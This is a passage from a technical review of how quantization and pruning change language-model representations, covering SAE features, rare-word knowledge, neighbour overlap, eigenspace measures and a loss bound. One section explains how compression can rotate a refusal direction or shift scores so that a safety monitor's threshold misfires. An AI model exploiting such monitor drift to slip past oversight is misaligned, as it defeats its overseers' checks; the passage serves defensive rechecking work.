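*Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters. It measures the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) divided by the total variance of the activations. After quantization to 4 bits, FVU rose only from 0.0035 to 0.0038 in the smaller model and from 0.0042 to 0.0044 in the larger one. The paper also checked that quantization had moved the activations by more than the SAE's normal error, so FVU didn't stay nearly flat just because the activations had barely changed.

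This can be true even if many features have changed, because FVU compares each compressed vector with its own reconstruction, not with the original vector. For example, an SAE might have two features, A for the first coordinate and B for the second.

| Token | Original vector | Compressed vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | (10, 0.5) |
| 2 | (4, 0) | (4, 0.5) |
| 3 | (7, 1) | (7, 1) |
| 4 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

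The SAE reconstructs every vector perfectly in both models, so FVU is 0 before and after compression. But B is now active on a token where it was inactive before, and its activity has a correlation of only 0.71 with its original activity, so it has degraded by Duan's standard. Even if the SAE stopped using B, FVU would be just 0.04, because nearly all the variance is in A.

A low FVU can be misleading. Borobia and colleagues applied a published SAE for Gemma 3 1B to a version of the model with half its weights pruned by Wanda. FVU rose from 0.011 to 0.024, so the SAE still explained 97.6% of the variance. But the model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020, which means it could barely predict text.

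Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, offer better evidence for reusing an SAE, because their tests go beyond reconstruction. They pruned half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B and compared each model's original SAE with one retrained on the pruned model. The original SAEs performed nearly as well, including on a test of whether one feature takes over part of another's role. This suggests that retraining improves the SAE little. However, an SAE can score well on these tests even if a particular feature no longer fires on the same inputs.

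### Rare features and rare words

*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) found that small models lose rare knowledge when compressed, which we might not expect if rare features resist compression. The study tested 27 downloadable builds, with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, at several levels of quantization. Each model had to use 429 rare English words in sentences and, separately, define them.

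At about 2.6 bits per weight, three builds stopped producing usable text. Most models above 3 billion parameters lost few correct definitions, but those below 2 billion lost between 20% and 67%. One of these smaller models, Granite-4.0-H-1B, still included the requested word 89% of the time, down from 91%, but its correct definitions fell from 84% to 48%. It no longer recognised "dirge" as an English word, yet wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Its correct definitions of common words fell by only 12%, so the difficulty of writing definitions can't explain the whole loss.

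Differences in frequency explain part of the conflict. A typical word on the list occurs about once in 4.6 million words of English. Duan counted only features active on at least one token in a thousand, so even the rarest of them is active thousands of times as often as such a word appears. Most of the listed words probably don't appear at all in the half a million tokens used for Gemma. The finding that rare features survive therefore doesn't cover features specific to words like "dirge", if any exist.

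Singh and colleagues offer another explanation as a hypothesis. A definition may require the model to combine several features, each slightly blurred by quantization. If a definition needed five features, and each was accurate enough 90% of the time, all five would be accurate enough only 59% of the time. Repeating a word from the prompt is much easier. The format also helps with repetition, because it stores the tensors that read and write tokens with more bits than most of the others. Singh and colleagues did not examine the models' activations, so neither part of this account has been tested.

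A model may be able to keep much of its knowledge after most of its features have fallen below a correlation of 0.9. In a build of Gemma-2-2B at about 2.6 bits, correct definitions fell only from 89% to 81%, while Duan's 4-bit version of the model kept just 12% of its features. The comparison is loose because the 2.6-bit build used a less damaging format and an instruction-tuned model. At 4 bits, the standard format in the definitions study caused no significant loss of correct definitions in any of the 27 builds with at least a billion parameters.

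### What to recheck before reusing a tool

A developer can't determine from the averages in these studies whether a particular tool still works. If the tool relies on a few SAE features, the developer should correlate the activity of those features in the original and compressed models, at the layer where the tool reads them. The text used for this comparison has to include plenty of cases in which the features should be active. Ordinary web text, for example, would contain almost no such cases for a detector of chemical-weapons questions.

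Other tools use a single direction instead of an SAE. A common example is the refusal direction, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Comparing the original's direction with the compressed model's by cosine similarity needs a baseline, because each direction is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. Varshney shows that two estimates from separate halves of the prompts have an expected cosine similarity of about

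1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts of each kind, d is the width of the layer, and ρ is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread of one coordinate within each kind. For the Qwen model in the study, n was 89, d was 1,536 and ρ was about 61, which gives a similarity of 0.982. Sampling noise alone could therefore account for a similarity of 0.98 between the original and compressed models.

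Varshney recommends measuring this baseline inside the compressed model, since quantization can make the estimate noisier. At 4 bits, the similarity between the two halves was 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The similarity to the original direction was 0.965, so the direction had turned about 15 degrees, more than noise would explain. At 8 bits, the similarity to the original direction was 0.9999, and Varshney detected no movement.

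Even if compression leaves the direction unchanged, a monitor's alarm threshold may be wrong. If compression adds the same amount to every score, the monitor still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones as well as before, so ranking measures such as AUROC do not change. But harmless prompts may now cross the old threshold. In a simulation of this kind, Varshney saw accuracy fall from 73.5% to 55.0% with no change in AUROC. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the loss when the signal had weakened. Plotting the compressed model's scores against the original's for the same prompts shows whether the scores have shifted or the signal has weakened.

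A tool that steers the model should be tested for its effect on the compressed model's output. Later layers can respond differently to a feature even when its pattern of activity is unchanged, and correlation would not reveal this. The test should also check for side effects, since a steering vector that still produces refusals might now produce them on harmless requests too.

If a tool fails these checks, the developer may not have to rebuild it from labelled examples. Mukherjee (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, transferred tools between 110 pairs of language models using a linear map fitted on unlabelled prompts. When the map was fitted only on ordinary questions, a transferred refusal direction had 54% of the effect of the target model's own. Adding unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool was meant for raised this to 102%. A compressed copy should usually be an easier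 target than a different model, but the developer would need to include that kind of prompt when fitting the map.

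## Whether changed neighbourhoods predict changed outputs

Whether lost neighbours change a system's output depends on how the system uses the representation. For a search engine that returns the ten documents closest to a query, the neighbour list is the output. If the lists before and after compression overlap by 0.8, two of the ten results have changed. The results may not be worse, because the new documents can be as relevant as the ones they replaced.

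A classifier can give the same answers even when many neighbours have changed. In the earlier six-point example, compression changed the nearest neighbour of two inputs, giving an overlap of 0.67. A classifier that labels every point above 50 "high" and the rest "low" gives each point the same label before and after compression, because the points moved only within their groups and the threshold lies between the groups.

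Now suppose compression also adds 60 to every position, so the points lie at 60, 62, 63, 160, 162 and 163. The shift doesn't change the distances between them, so the overlap is still 0.67. But every point is now above 50, so A, B and C change from "low" to "high". If compression had only added 60 to the original positions, the overlap would have been 1 and half the labels would still have changed.

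Retraining the classifier on the shifted points would move the threshold to about 110 and restore all the labels. Much of the published evidence comes from classifiers that researchers retrained on each representation, so it provides little information about shifts of this kind. A compressed language model usually keeps its original output layer, sometimes in rounded form, so it is more like the classifier with the fixed threshold.

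Text embeddings show a similar contrast between searching and classifying. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2025) reports that removing most of an embedding's dimensions lowers performance only slightly on classification and clustering, but more on retrieval and sentence similarity, which depend on finer distinctions.

### Word embeddings trained a year apart

In *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020) tested whether neighbour overlap predicts changed outputs. Companies often retrain their models on new data, which can change the predictions for no good reason. In one case, training word embeddings on 1% more text changed 15% of the predictions in a sentiment task.

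They trained embeddings on two copies of Wikipedia, collected about a year apart in 2017 and 2018, with three algorithms: CBOW (a form of word2vec), GloVe and matrix completion. The embeddings had 25 to 800 dimensions, with entries stored at 1 to 32 bits, where 32 is full precision. They paired each 2017 embedding with the 2018 embedding that had the same number of dimensions and the same precision, trained the same kind of model on each, and counted how often the two models gave different predictions. The models were linear classifiers that judged the sentiment of sentences, on four datasets, and small recurrent networks that found names in news text.

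Disagreement fell as the embeddings took up more memory. For embeddings of up to about 1,000 bits per word, the trend was roughly

disagreement ≈ C − 1.3 × log₂(M)

where M is the number of bits per word, disagreement is in percentage points, and C depends on the task. Going from 100 to 800 bits is three doublings, so it should reduce disagreement by about 3.9 points. Doubling the precision helped slightly more than doubling the width (1.4 points against 1.2), but precision above 4 bits made little further difference.

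Leszczynski and colleagues then checked which measures of similarity between two embeddings predicted the disagreement. For neighbour overlap, they used the five nearest neighbours of 1,000 words drawn from the 10,000 most frequent. Semantic displacement is the average cosine distance between a word's two vectors after one embedding is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible. Pairwise inner product (PIP) loss measures the difference between the two embeddings' tables of dot products between word vectors. The other two measures in the table, eigenspace overlap and eigenspace instability, compare the predictions that linear models can make from each embedding.

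| Measure | Correlation with disagreement | Wrong choices | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | 0.74 to 0.92 | 11% to 23% | 0.23 to 1.07 |
| Eigenspace instability | 0.68 to 0.84 | 15% to 24% | 0.28 to 1.42 |
| Semantic displacement | 0.16 to 0.70 | 24% to 47% | 0.27 to 3.73 |
| Eigenspace overlap | 0.01 to 0.63 | 28% to 52% | 0.20 to 3.60 |
| PIP loss | −0.40 to 0.56 | 28% to 64% | 0.74 to 3.63 |

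The ranges cover nine combinations of three tasks and three algorithms. The first column of figures gives Spearman's rank correlation, calculated after subtracting both overlap scores from 1, so that higher scores mean less similarity. The next gives the share of cases in which the measure picked the less stable of two pairs of embeddings; guessing would give 50%. The last column compares only pairs that use the same amount of memory and gives the difference in disagreement, in percentage points, between the pair the measure picked and the most stable pair.

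More memory probably makes embeddings share more neighbours and also makes their predictions agree more, so overlap and disagreement could be correlated only because both depend on memory. The last column is therefore better evidence than the correlations. Always choosing the highest precision that the memory allowed gave 0.60 to 3.94 points of excess disagreement. Choosing by neighbour overlap did better than this rule, and better than always choosing the lowest precision, in all nine combinations, so overlap predicts something that the amount of memory does not.

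However, this experiment measured disagreement between two retrainings at the same level of compression, not between an original and its compressed version. These two kinds of disagreement can be very different. For example, a compression method that gave every word the same vector would destroy the embeddings, yet the two retrainings would never disagree, because both classifiers would give the same answer to every sentence. An engineer therefore can't use the memory rule to estimate how many predictions will change when an existing model is compressed. The link between shared neighbours and shared predictions is more likely to carry over, but that needs a separate test.

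The results may also be less clear for language models. Leszczynski and colleagues trained small, three-layer versions of BERT on samples of the same two Wikipedia copies. They rounded only the models' output vectors, so no rounding error passed through the network. Precision above 4 bits again made little difference, but the effect of width was noisier than for word embeddings.

### Why subspaces matter for linear predictions

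Neighbour overlap predicted disagreement well, but no theorem explains why. The eigenspace measures have a mathematical link to predictions, at least for linear regression.

A linear readout predicts a number for each input by taking a weighted sum of the activations. For n inputs, its predictions form a list of n numbers, and the lists produced by all possible weights make up a subspace. Two representations with the same subspace allow exactly the same linear predictions, even if one has been stretched so much that many inputs have new neighbours.

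May, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Downstream Performance of Compressed Word Embeddings*, measure how much of this subspace compression preserves. Let U be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the subspace of the original embedding, and let V be the same for the compressed one. If the widths are d and d′, then

eigenspace overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / max(d, d′)

The eigenspace overlap score is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For linear regression, their theorem implies that if compression keeps the width and the true labels are random combinations of the columns of U, the average extra squared error from compression, divided by the average squared label, is 1 minus this score.

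Eigenspace overlap reflects the average task, so a high overlap can accompany a large loss on a particular task. Suppose an embedding has 100 directions and compression replaces one of them with something unrelated. The overlap is 0.99, and an average task loses 1% of its signal, but a task that depends only on the lost direction loses all of it. May and colleagues used an average because worst-case guarantees were too pessimistic to explain their results. An average also suits an embedding that many tasks share, but it guarantees little about any one of them.

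Leszczynski and colleagues adapted this idea to disagreement between two models. When least squares fits a linear regression to a list of labels y, its predictions on the same inputs are Py for one embedding and P′y for the other, where P = UUᵀ and P′ = VVᵀ. Their squared difference is

‖Py − P′y‖² = yᵀ(P + P′ − 2P′P)y

The squares P² and P′² simplify to P and P′ because projecting onto a subspace twice has the same effect as projecting once. If the labels are random with mean zero and covariance Σ, averaging over them replaces yyᵀ with Σ. Dividing by the average squared length of y gives

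eigenspace instability = tr((P + P′ − 2P′P)Σ) / tr(Σ)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is their Proposition 1: eigenspace instability equals the average squared disagreement between the two regressions, relative to the size of the labels.

The matrix Σ determines how much weight each direction gets. Leszczynski and colleagues gave much more weight to directions with high variance in the widest, full-precision embeddings. This weighting probably explains most of the difference between the two eigenspace measures in the table, since eigenspace overlap weights all directions equally and its correlation with disagreement was as low as 0.01. They chose both the strength of the weighting and the number of neighbours by finding the values that best predicted disagreement on validation data.

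Eigenspace instability is supported by a theorem, but it correlated less well with disagreement than neighbour overlap did in six of the nine combinations. The theorem covers regressions with random labels, while the tasks involved classification with particular labels. It also assumes that each regression is fitted afresh. In the six-point example, if we add a column of ones to give the regression an intercept and count all directions equally, eigenspace instability is about 0.00003. Adding 60 to every compressed position doesn't change this value, because the new regression adjusts its intercept. So eigenspace instability, like neighbour overlap, doesn't detect the shift that changed three labels.

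### Comparing compressed embeddings with their originals

May and colleagues did compare compressed embeddings with the originals, but they measured how well the downstream model performed, not how many of its predictions changed. On a question-answering task, the older measures they tested had rank correlations of only 0.46 to 0.62 with the score, ignoring sign. For example, one GloVe embedding was compressed 32-fold by rounding, and another had a sixth of the original dimensions. The rounded one had a PIP loss over 30% higher, yet it scored more than 2.5 points higher. Using eigenspace overlap to choose between two compressed embeddings led to, at best, half as many mistakes as using the next best measure. May and colleagues did not test neighbour overlap.

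Inkiriwang, Bölücü and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need All Those Dimensions?*, did test it, under the name "neighbourhood precision". They compressed sentence embeddings from GloVe, BERT and E5 (a model trained to produce text embeddings) by removing dimensions, rounding to 8 bits, or both, and then measured performance on 21 datasets. The next table gives the rank correlation between each measure and performance.

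| Embedding and measure | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, neighbour overlap | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| GloVe, eigenspace overlap | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| GloVe, EOSk | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| BERT, neighbour overlap | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| BERT, eigenspace overlap | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| BERT, EOSk | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
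| E5, neighbour overlap | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| E5, eigenspace overlap | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| E5, EOSk | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The correlation of 0.20 for BERT on retrieval is surprisingly low, given that the neighbours are the output in retrieval. The researchers measured how good the results were rather than how much they changed, and replacing poor results may do no harm or may even help. This BERT model had no special training for search, which may be why overlap with its original neighbours predicted so little. E5 was trained to place related texts close together, and its correlation was 0.80.

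EOSk is a version of eigenspace overlap that Inkiriwang and colleagues designed for embeddings in which one direction dominates. In BERT and E5, a single direction contributes far more than any other to cosine similarity, but a classifier trained on the embeddings gives it little weight. EOSk therefore removes the k directions with the highest variance from both embeddings before comparing the rest. (This k has nothing to do with the number of neighbours, and was 1 in all their experiments.)

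On every kind of task, EOSk predicted performance better than eigenspace overlap for BERT and E5, but worse for GloVe. Removing one direction probably did not cause the improvement. Eigenspace overlap, as May and colleagues define it, counts every direction equally, so one direction out of several hundred can barely change it. EOSk also limits how many directions it compares and divides by that number instead of the width of the larger embedding. This changes how it scores embeddings of different widths and could easily matter more. Testing EOSk with k set to 0 would separate the two effects.

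A local Procrustes measure predicted clustering performance best. It measures how closely the neighbours around each input keep their arrangement, ignoring rotation and scaling. Its correlation with clustering performance was 0.90 for BERT and 0.86 for E5, compared with 0.28 and 0.35 for neighbour overlap. For classification, it did worse than overlap with all three embeddings. No measure was best for everything, so the choice of measure should depend on what the compressed embeddings are for.

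### Predicting how well two models combine

*To Align or Not To Align* gives more evidence that neighbour overlap can predict an outcome better than CKA does, though the outcome concerns combining models rather than compressing them. It introduces a score called COMPASS for deciding which pairs of models are worth combining.

In the first test, researchers used small trained adapters to connect 72 pairs of image and text models, then searched for the right caption for each image. The models' neighbour overlap before this training correlated with the search success rate at 0.84 on one dataset and 0.83 on another, compared with 0.63 and 0.68 for CKA. The relationship also held among pairs whose image models came from the same family, with a median rank correlation of 0.80, so broad differences between families do not fully explain it.

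The second test is closer to compression because it also changes the weights of a working model. The researchers trained copies of one image model on different tasks, averaged the weights of two copies, and measured how much of their accuracy the merged model kept. Across 392 merges, retained accuracy had a correlation of 0.67 with neighbour overlap and 0.25 with CKA. However, the test measured overlap between the two copies before they were merged, whereas a compression study measures it between the original model and the compressed one.

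The full COMPASS score multiplies the pair's overlap by an estimate of how well models of that kind suit the operation. This raised the correlations to 0.90 and 0.91 for captions and to 0.70 for merging. The estimate has to be defined differently for each use, and *To Align or Not To Align* does not define it for compression.

### A bound on the change in loss

None of these methods accounts for a language model's output layer. *PRISM* (Lin and Sun, 2026) does so by deriving an upper limit on how much compression can change the model's average loss. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

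The argument relies on a hypothetical hybrid model that feeds the compressed model's final representations into the original's output layer. Going from the original to the hybrid changes only the representations, and going from the hybrid to the compressed model changes only the output layer. The total change in loss can't be larger than the changes in loss from these two steps added together.

For the first change, the loss on a token can change by at most K times the distance that its representation moved, where K is the largest distance between any two token vectors in the output layer. That distance has a part due to length and a part due to direction. For vectors a and b at an angle θ,

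‖a − b‖² = (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² + 2‖a‖‖b‖(1 − cos θ)

The same identity holds for whole sets of vectors, with their root-mean-square lengths ρ and ρ′ in place of the individual lengths, and an overall similarity Ω in place of the cosine. The bound is then

change in loss ≤ K × √((ρ − ρ′)² + 2ρρ′(1 − Ω)) + γ

Lin and Sun call the two terms under the root scale and shape. The last term, γ, measures how much the two output layers' results differ when given the same representations, and it is zero if the output layer has not been compressed. This form of the bound compares the vectors coordinate by coordinate, so it would detect the added 60 that neighbour overlap misses. Another version, for rotated models, first finds the best-fitting rotation.

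In one 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, tested on multiple-choice questions, compression raised the root-mean-square length of the representations from 138.95 to 140.35. Ω was 0.9765, which corresponds to a turn of about 12 degrees, similar to the one Chen and colleagues measured in Qwen3-32B. The scale term is about 2 and the shape term about 917, so nearly all the change is in direction. With a K of about 2.6, the representations contribute 79 to the bound and the output layer 19. The total bound is therefore 98, whereas the actual change in loss was 0.036.

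The bound is about 2,750 times too large because it assumes every token is as sensitive as possible. It also ignores that increases in loss on some tokens cancel decreases on others. Engineers therefore cannot use it to estimate how much the loss has changed, and Lin and Sun recommend using it to rank versions and diagnose what changed. Across two models and five tests, the rank correlation between the bound and the actual change in loss averaged 0.875 for quantized versions. CKA and SVCCA both reached 0.899 on the same versions, and none of the differences between the measures was statistically reliable.

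The bound is useful because it separates the sources of error. In a 6-bit version of Qwen3-8B, the representations were almost intact, with an Ω of 0.9997 on one test, and the rounded output layer accounted for three quarters of the bound. Neighbour overlap would miss the output layer's contribution, because it compares the vectors before they reach that layer.

### From a ranking to a verdict on one model

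The correlation across many compressed models can be high even when judgements about individual models are poor, partly because the models in these studies usually differ greatly. Lin and Sun ranked versions from 2 to 16 bits, and almost any measure of damage will place a 2-bit model below an 8-bit one. Engineers more often have to choose between versions of the same size.

Their published figures for Llama-3.1-8B include four 4-bit versions made by different methods. The rank correlation between the bound and the change in loss, averaged over the five tests, is 0.92 across all versions but only 0.48 across the four 4-bit versions. On the multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the bound ranked the least affected 4-bit version correctly but reversed the order of the other three. Four versions are too few for a precise estimate, but we would expect a drop when the easy comparisons are removed.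 Neighbour overlap probably has the same problem, since the word embeddings it ranked well also varied greatly in size.

In some individual cases, distortion predicts the change in loss poorly. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the 2-bit version had by far the most distorted representations, but its loss on the reading test SQuAD changed by only 0.014, while the loss of a much less distorted 4-bit version changed by 0.409. The 2-bit version's loss on trivia questions did change by 1.10. Its small change on SQuAD may mean that large increases and decreases in loss on different tokens cancelled out, much as fixed and broken answers cancel in an accuracy score. If so, the distortion was a better warning than the average loss, and prediction disagreement would probably have revealed the damage.

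Even when overlap correlates strongly with an outcome, predictions for individual cases can also have large errors. With a linear correlation of 0.84, as in the first caption test, predictions based on overlap have a typical error 54% as large as the error from always guessing the average. With a correlation of 0.67, as for merging, the typical error is 74% as large. For word embeddings, even the best results included a wrong choice in at least one of every nine comparisons.

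The relationship between overlap and disagreement also depends on the model and task. An overlap of 0.85 might go with 2% changed answers in one task and 15% in another, because tasks differ in how close their inputs lie to a decision boundary. An analyst can estimate the relationship for a particular model and task by making several compressed versions with similar settings and plotting disagreement against overlap. If the points lie close to a curve, the overlap of a new version made in the same way gives a reasonable estimate of its disagreement. If they are widely scattered, overlap isn't a useful predictor for that task.

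Predicting changed outputs from neighbourhood overlap is rarely worth the trouble for a finished model with a known task. Running the probe set through both models produces the representations needed to measure overlap, and usually the outputs as well, so the analyst can count the changed answers directly. Lin and Sun make the same point about their bound, since the run that supplies the representations also supplies the loss. Their bound is more useful when there are very few inputs. With eight text sequences per test, the version of the bound that allows for rotation had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking by change in loss on 512 sequences, compared with 0.80 for the change in loss measured on the same eight sequences.

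Neighbour overlap is most useful as a predictor when the outputs don't exist yet. For example, a company may provide the same embeddings to many teams, some of which haven't built their classifiers yet. Overlap can help the company choose between two compressed versions without training a classifier for every possible use. The company could then train classifiers for two or three of the most important tasks to check whether the chosen version changes more predictions than those teams can accept.

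## Finding the inputs that compression affected

In a probe set of 1,000 inputs, an average overlap of 0.90 can mean that every input lost a tenth of its neighbours, or that 100 inputs lost all of theirs. If those 100 are the only inputs in Portuguese, the compressed model may work well for most users but fail for those who write in Portuguese. The analyst already has a score for each input, and so can look for such a group without running either model again.

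### Ranking the probe set

It is better to sort the inputs by how much lower each one's overlap is after compression than after a harmless change, such as a rerun of the original model. The fifty or so with the largest drops can then be read alongside their neighbours in both models. Sorting by overlap alone is simpler, but inputs in crowded regions have many near-ties and score low even after a harmless change. An input that scores 0.6 in a rerun and 0.5 after quantization has lost only 0.1. One that goes from 1.0 to 0.6 has lost 0.4 and should be read first, although its final score is higher.

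Some inputs will be at the bottom of the list by luck. With k = 10, there are only eleven possible scores, so a few near-ties in distance can move an input far down the list. To check, the analyst can keep the lowest inputs as queries, replace all the other inputs with new ones of the same kind, and compute the overlap again. Inputs that still score low were probably affected by compression.

The next step is to check whether the lowest-scoring inputs have something in common, such as a class, a language, a topic or a rare word. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 inputs are in Portuguese. A random selection of 100 inputs would contain about 5 of these and rarely more than 10, so finding 20 among the lowest-scoring 100 is strong evidence of a pattern. But an analyst who tests forty such groupings at the usual 5% level should expect about two false alarms. One remedy is to look for patterns in half of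 the probe set and test them in the other half.

An input can score low because it is rare in the probe set, even if it isn't rare in the world. If the probe set has only four Portuguese texts, at least seven of each one's ten nearest neighbours must be in other languages. The candidates for those places may all be about equally far away, so small errors could easily change which ones are among the ten. Adding more Portuguese texts would show whether the low scores came from the model or from the choice of inputs.

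### PNKA, a version of CKA for single inputs

Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, propose a score for each input called pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA). It compares the two tables of dot products used in linear CKA one row at a time. If Kᵢ is the row for input i in the original model's table and Lᵢ is the same row in the compressed model's, then

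PNKA of input i = (Kᵢ · Lᵢ) / (‖Kᵢ‖ × ‖Lᵢ‖)

This is the cosine similarity between the two rows. It is 1 if the input has the same pattern of dot products with all the others in both models. Rotating or uniformly scaling either representation doesn't change the score. CKA is a weighted sum of the PNKA scores, with weight ‖Kᵢ‖‖Lᵢ‖ / (‖K‖‖L‖) on input i. Inputs far from the average have longer rows and therefore larger weights, which helps explain why outliers can dominate CKA.

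Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of image networks from different random seeds and compared them on 10,000 test photographs. Photographs with higher PNKA scores had more nearest neighbours in common between the two networks. Most scores were high, but on average 710 photographs scored below 0.85. The two networks disagreed most on these photographs, and most of them were misclassified. The experiment compared networks trained from different seeds, not an original with its compressed version, so the link between low PNKA and disagreement still needs testing for compression.

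Like CKA, PNKA is insensitive to small rearrangements. In the earlier six-point example, only B and E changed their nearest neighbour, yet all six points have a PNKA of 0.99996. The scores can't differ in size here because the representations are one-dimensional, which makes every row of a similarity table a multiple of the same list. Per-input overlap measures lost neighbours more directly, while PNKA is more useful for finding inputs that moved relative to the whole probe set.

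### Whether the new neighbours are of the same kind

Losing neighbours may do no harm if the new ones are just as suitable. When the inputs have labels, the analyst can measure label agreement, the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that have its label. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) averaged label agreement over inputs to find the layers that best grouped proteins and images by class.

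For example, suppose a photograph of a beagle has eight beagles among its ten nearest neighbours, and compression replaces four of those beagles. The overlap is 0.6 whatever replaces them. Label agreement stays at 0.8 if the new neighbours are other beagles, but falls to 0.4 if they are foxhounds, in which case the photograph has moved towards another class.

Label agreement depends on how fine the labels are. If every photograph is labelled "dog", replacing beagle neighbours with foxhounds doesn't change the score. Small classes also limit the score, since a photograph from a class of six can have at most five neighbours from its own class. Valeriani and colleagues used k = 10 for protein families with at least ten members and k = 30 for image classes with 300 images each. When measuring the effect of compression, the change in each input's score is more informative than the change in the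 average, because some inputs can gain same-class neighbours while others lose them.

Search engines are a real example, with human judgements of relevance instead of class labels. In *Where Post-Training Quantization Breaks Text Embedders*, Han (2026) quantized the weights of five text-embedding models to 4 bits, with a separate scale for every 16 weights. This replaced 13% to 22% of the top ten results, but 97.8% of the documents that dropped out were not relevant to the query.

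That last figure is weak evidence that the swaps were harmless, because each query in the largest collection has only one to three relevant documents, so at least seven of its ten results are irrelevant to begin with. The share of irrelevant documents among those pushed out stayed high even at 2 bits, where three of the five models lost nearly all their relevant results. The overlap for relevant documents alone is more informative. At 4 bits it was 0.944 to 0.970, well above the 0.78 to 0.87 for all results, so most of the swaps were harmless. Relevant documents probably stayed in the results partly because they tend to rank near the top, far from the cut-off at ten.

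Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, report more harm at 4 bits. In the four embedding models they tabulate, 15% to 24% of queries lost a relevant document from the top ten. Their measure is stricter, since a query with many relevant documents counts as damaged if it loses just one. They also used coarser scaling, with one scale for every 128 weights, but this can't explain the whole difference. With the same group size, Han's version of one shared model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, lost 1.3% of its ranking score, while theirs lost 7.5%. The test collections and the details of the rounding also differed.

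### Images that pruned networks treat differently

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues showed that pruning can affect some images far more than others. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate the effect of pruning from random variation between training runs. For each test image, they found the most common answer among the 30 unpruned networks and among the 30 pruned ones. If the two answers differed, they called the image a pruning identified exemplar, or PIE.

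| ImageNet networks | Accuracy | Classes significantly affected | PIEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | | |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

A class counts as affected if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the overall accuracy did. At 90% pruning, 637 of the 1,000 classes were affected, and about one in ten test images was a PIE.

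These results need a baseline, and the row for 16-bit weights provides one. Storing weights in 16 bits is nearly harmless, yet 58 of the 1,000 classes were "significantly" affected, close to the 50 or so expected by chance at a 5% significance level. The 2,019 PIEs in that row probably come mostly from differences between two sets of training runs. The 50%-pruned networks have only 174 more PIEs than this baseline, and the 90%-pruned networks have over 3,000 more.

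Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images, without telling them which were PIEs. The participants judged that 44% of the PIEs required fine distinctions, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the other images. The official label was wrong, or couldn't be determined from the image, for 20% of the PIEs and 9% of the others. The unpruned networks were right on only about 40% of the PIEs. Some of this follows from how PIEs are defined, since networks are most likely to disagree about images that were hard to begin with. These results also mean that a changed answer is sometimes no worse than the old one.

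### Uneven damage in language models

In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) quantized four language models to between 8 and 2 bits. They measured correctness agreement, the share of questions that both the original and the quantized model answer correctly. Like prediction disagreement, this can't be calculated from the two models' accuracies, because two models that are each 60% accurate can both be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the questions.

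Correctness agreement is easy to misread. On the science questions of the ARC test, the original Mistral-7B was right on 80.8%, its 6-bit version was right on 71.0%, and both were right on the same 68.2%. Rababah and colleagues conclude that 31.8% of decisions flipped, but this includes questions that both models got wrong. Quantization changed 12.6% of the answers from right to wrong (80.8 − 68.2) and 2.8% from wrong to right (71.0 − 68.2), a total of 15.4%.

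Even 15.4% may overstate the effect of quantization. Mistral's accuracy on ARC fell by 9.8 points from the original to the 8-bit version, but by only another 2.8 points from 8 to 2 bits. Vicuna-7B gained 10.5 points at 8 bits. Rounding to 8 bits rarely has such large effects, so the originals may have run with different software or prompts. The quantized versions are easier to compare with one another. From 8 to 2 bits, correctness agreement on ARC fell from 57.3% to 50.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 67.8% to 65.3% for Mistral.

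Neither accuracy nor correctness agreement shows which kinds of questions a model answers worse after compression. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026), Wu, Semenova and colleagues applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and sorted factual questions by how well known their subjects were. After mild compression, such as 4-bit rounding or removing 30% of the weights, the models failed on 22% to 35% of the questions they had previously answered correctly.

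The models remained most accurate on well-known subjects, but they lost a larger share of their knowledge about these than about obscure ones. When pruning removed 5% of the layers, for example, one model lost 19% of its correct answers about obscure subjects and 38% to 40% of its other correct answers. Rare SAE features also survived better, though no study connects the two findings. The result seems to conflict with the loss of rare words that Singh and colleagues found, but they saw that loss mainly in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of factual questions, so rarity alone does not reliably predict what compression will damage.

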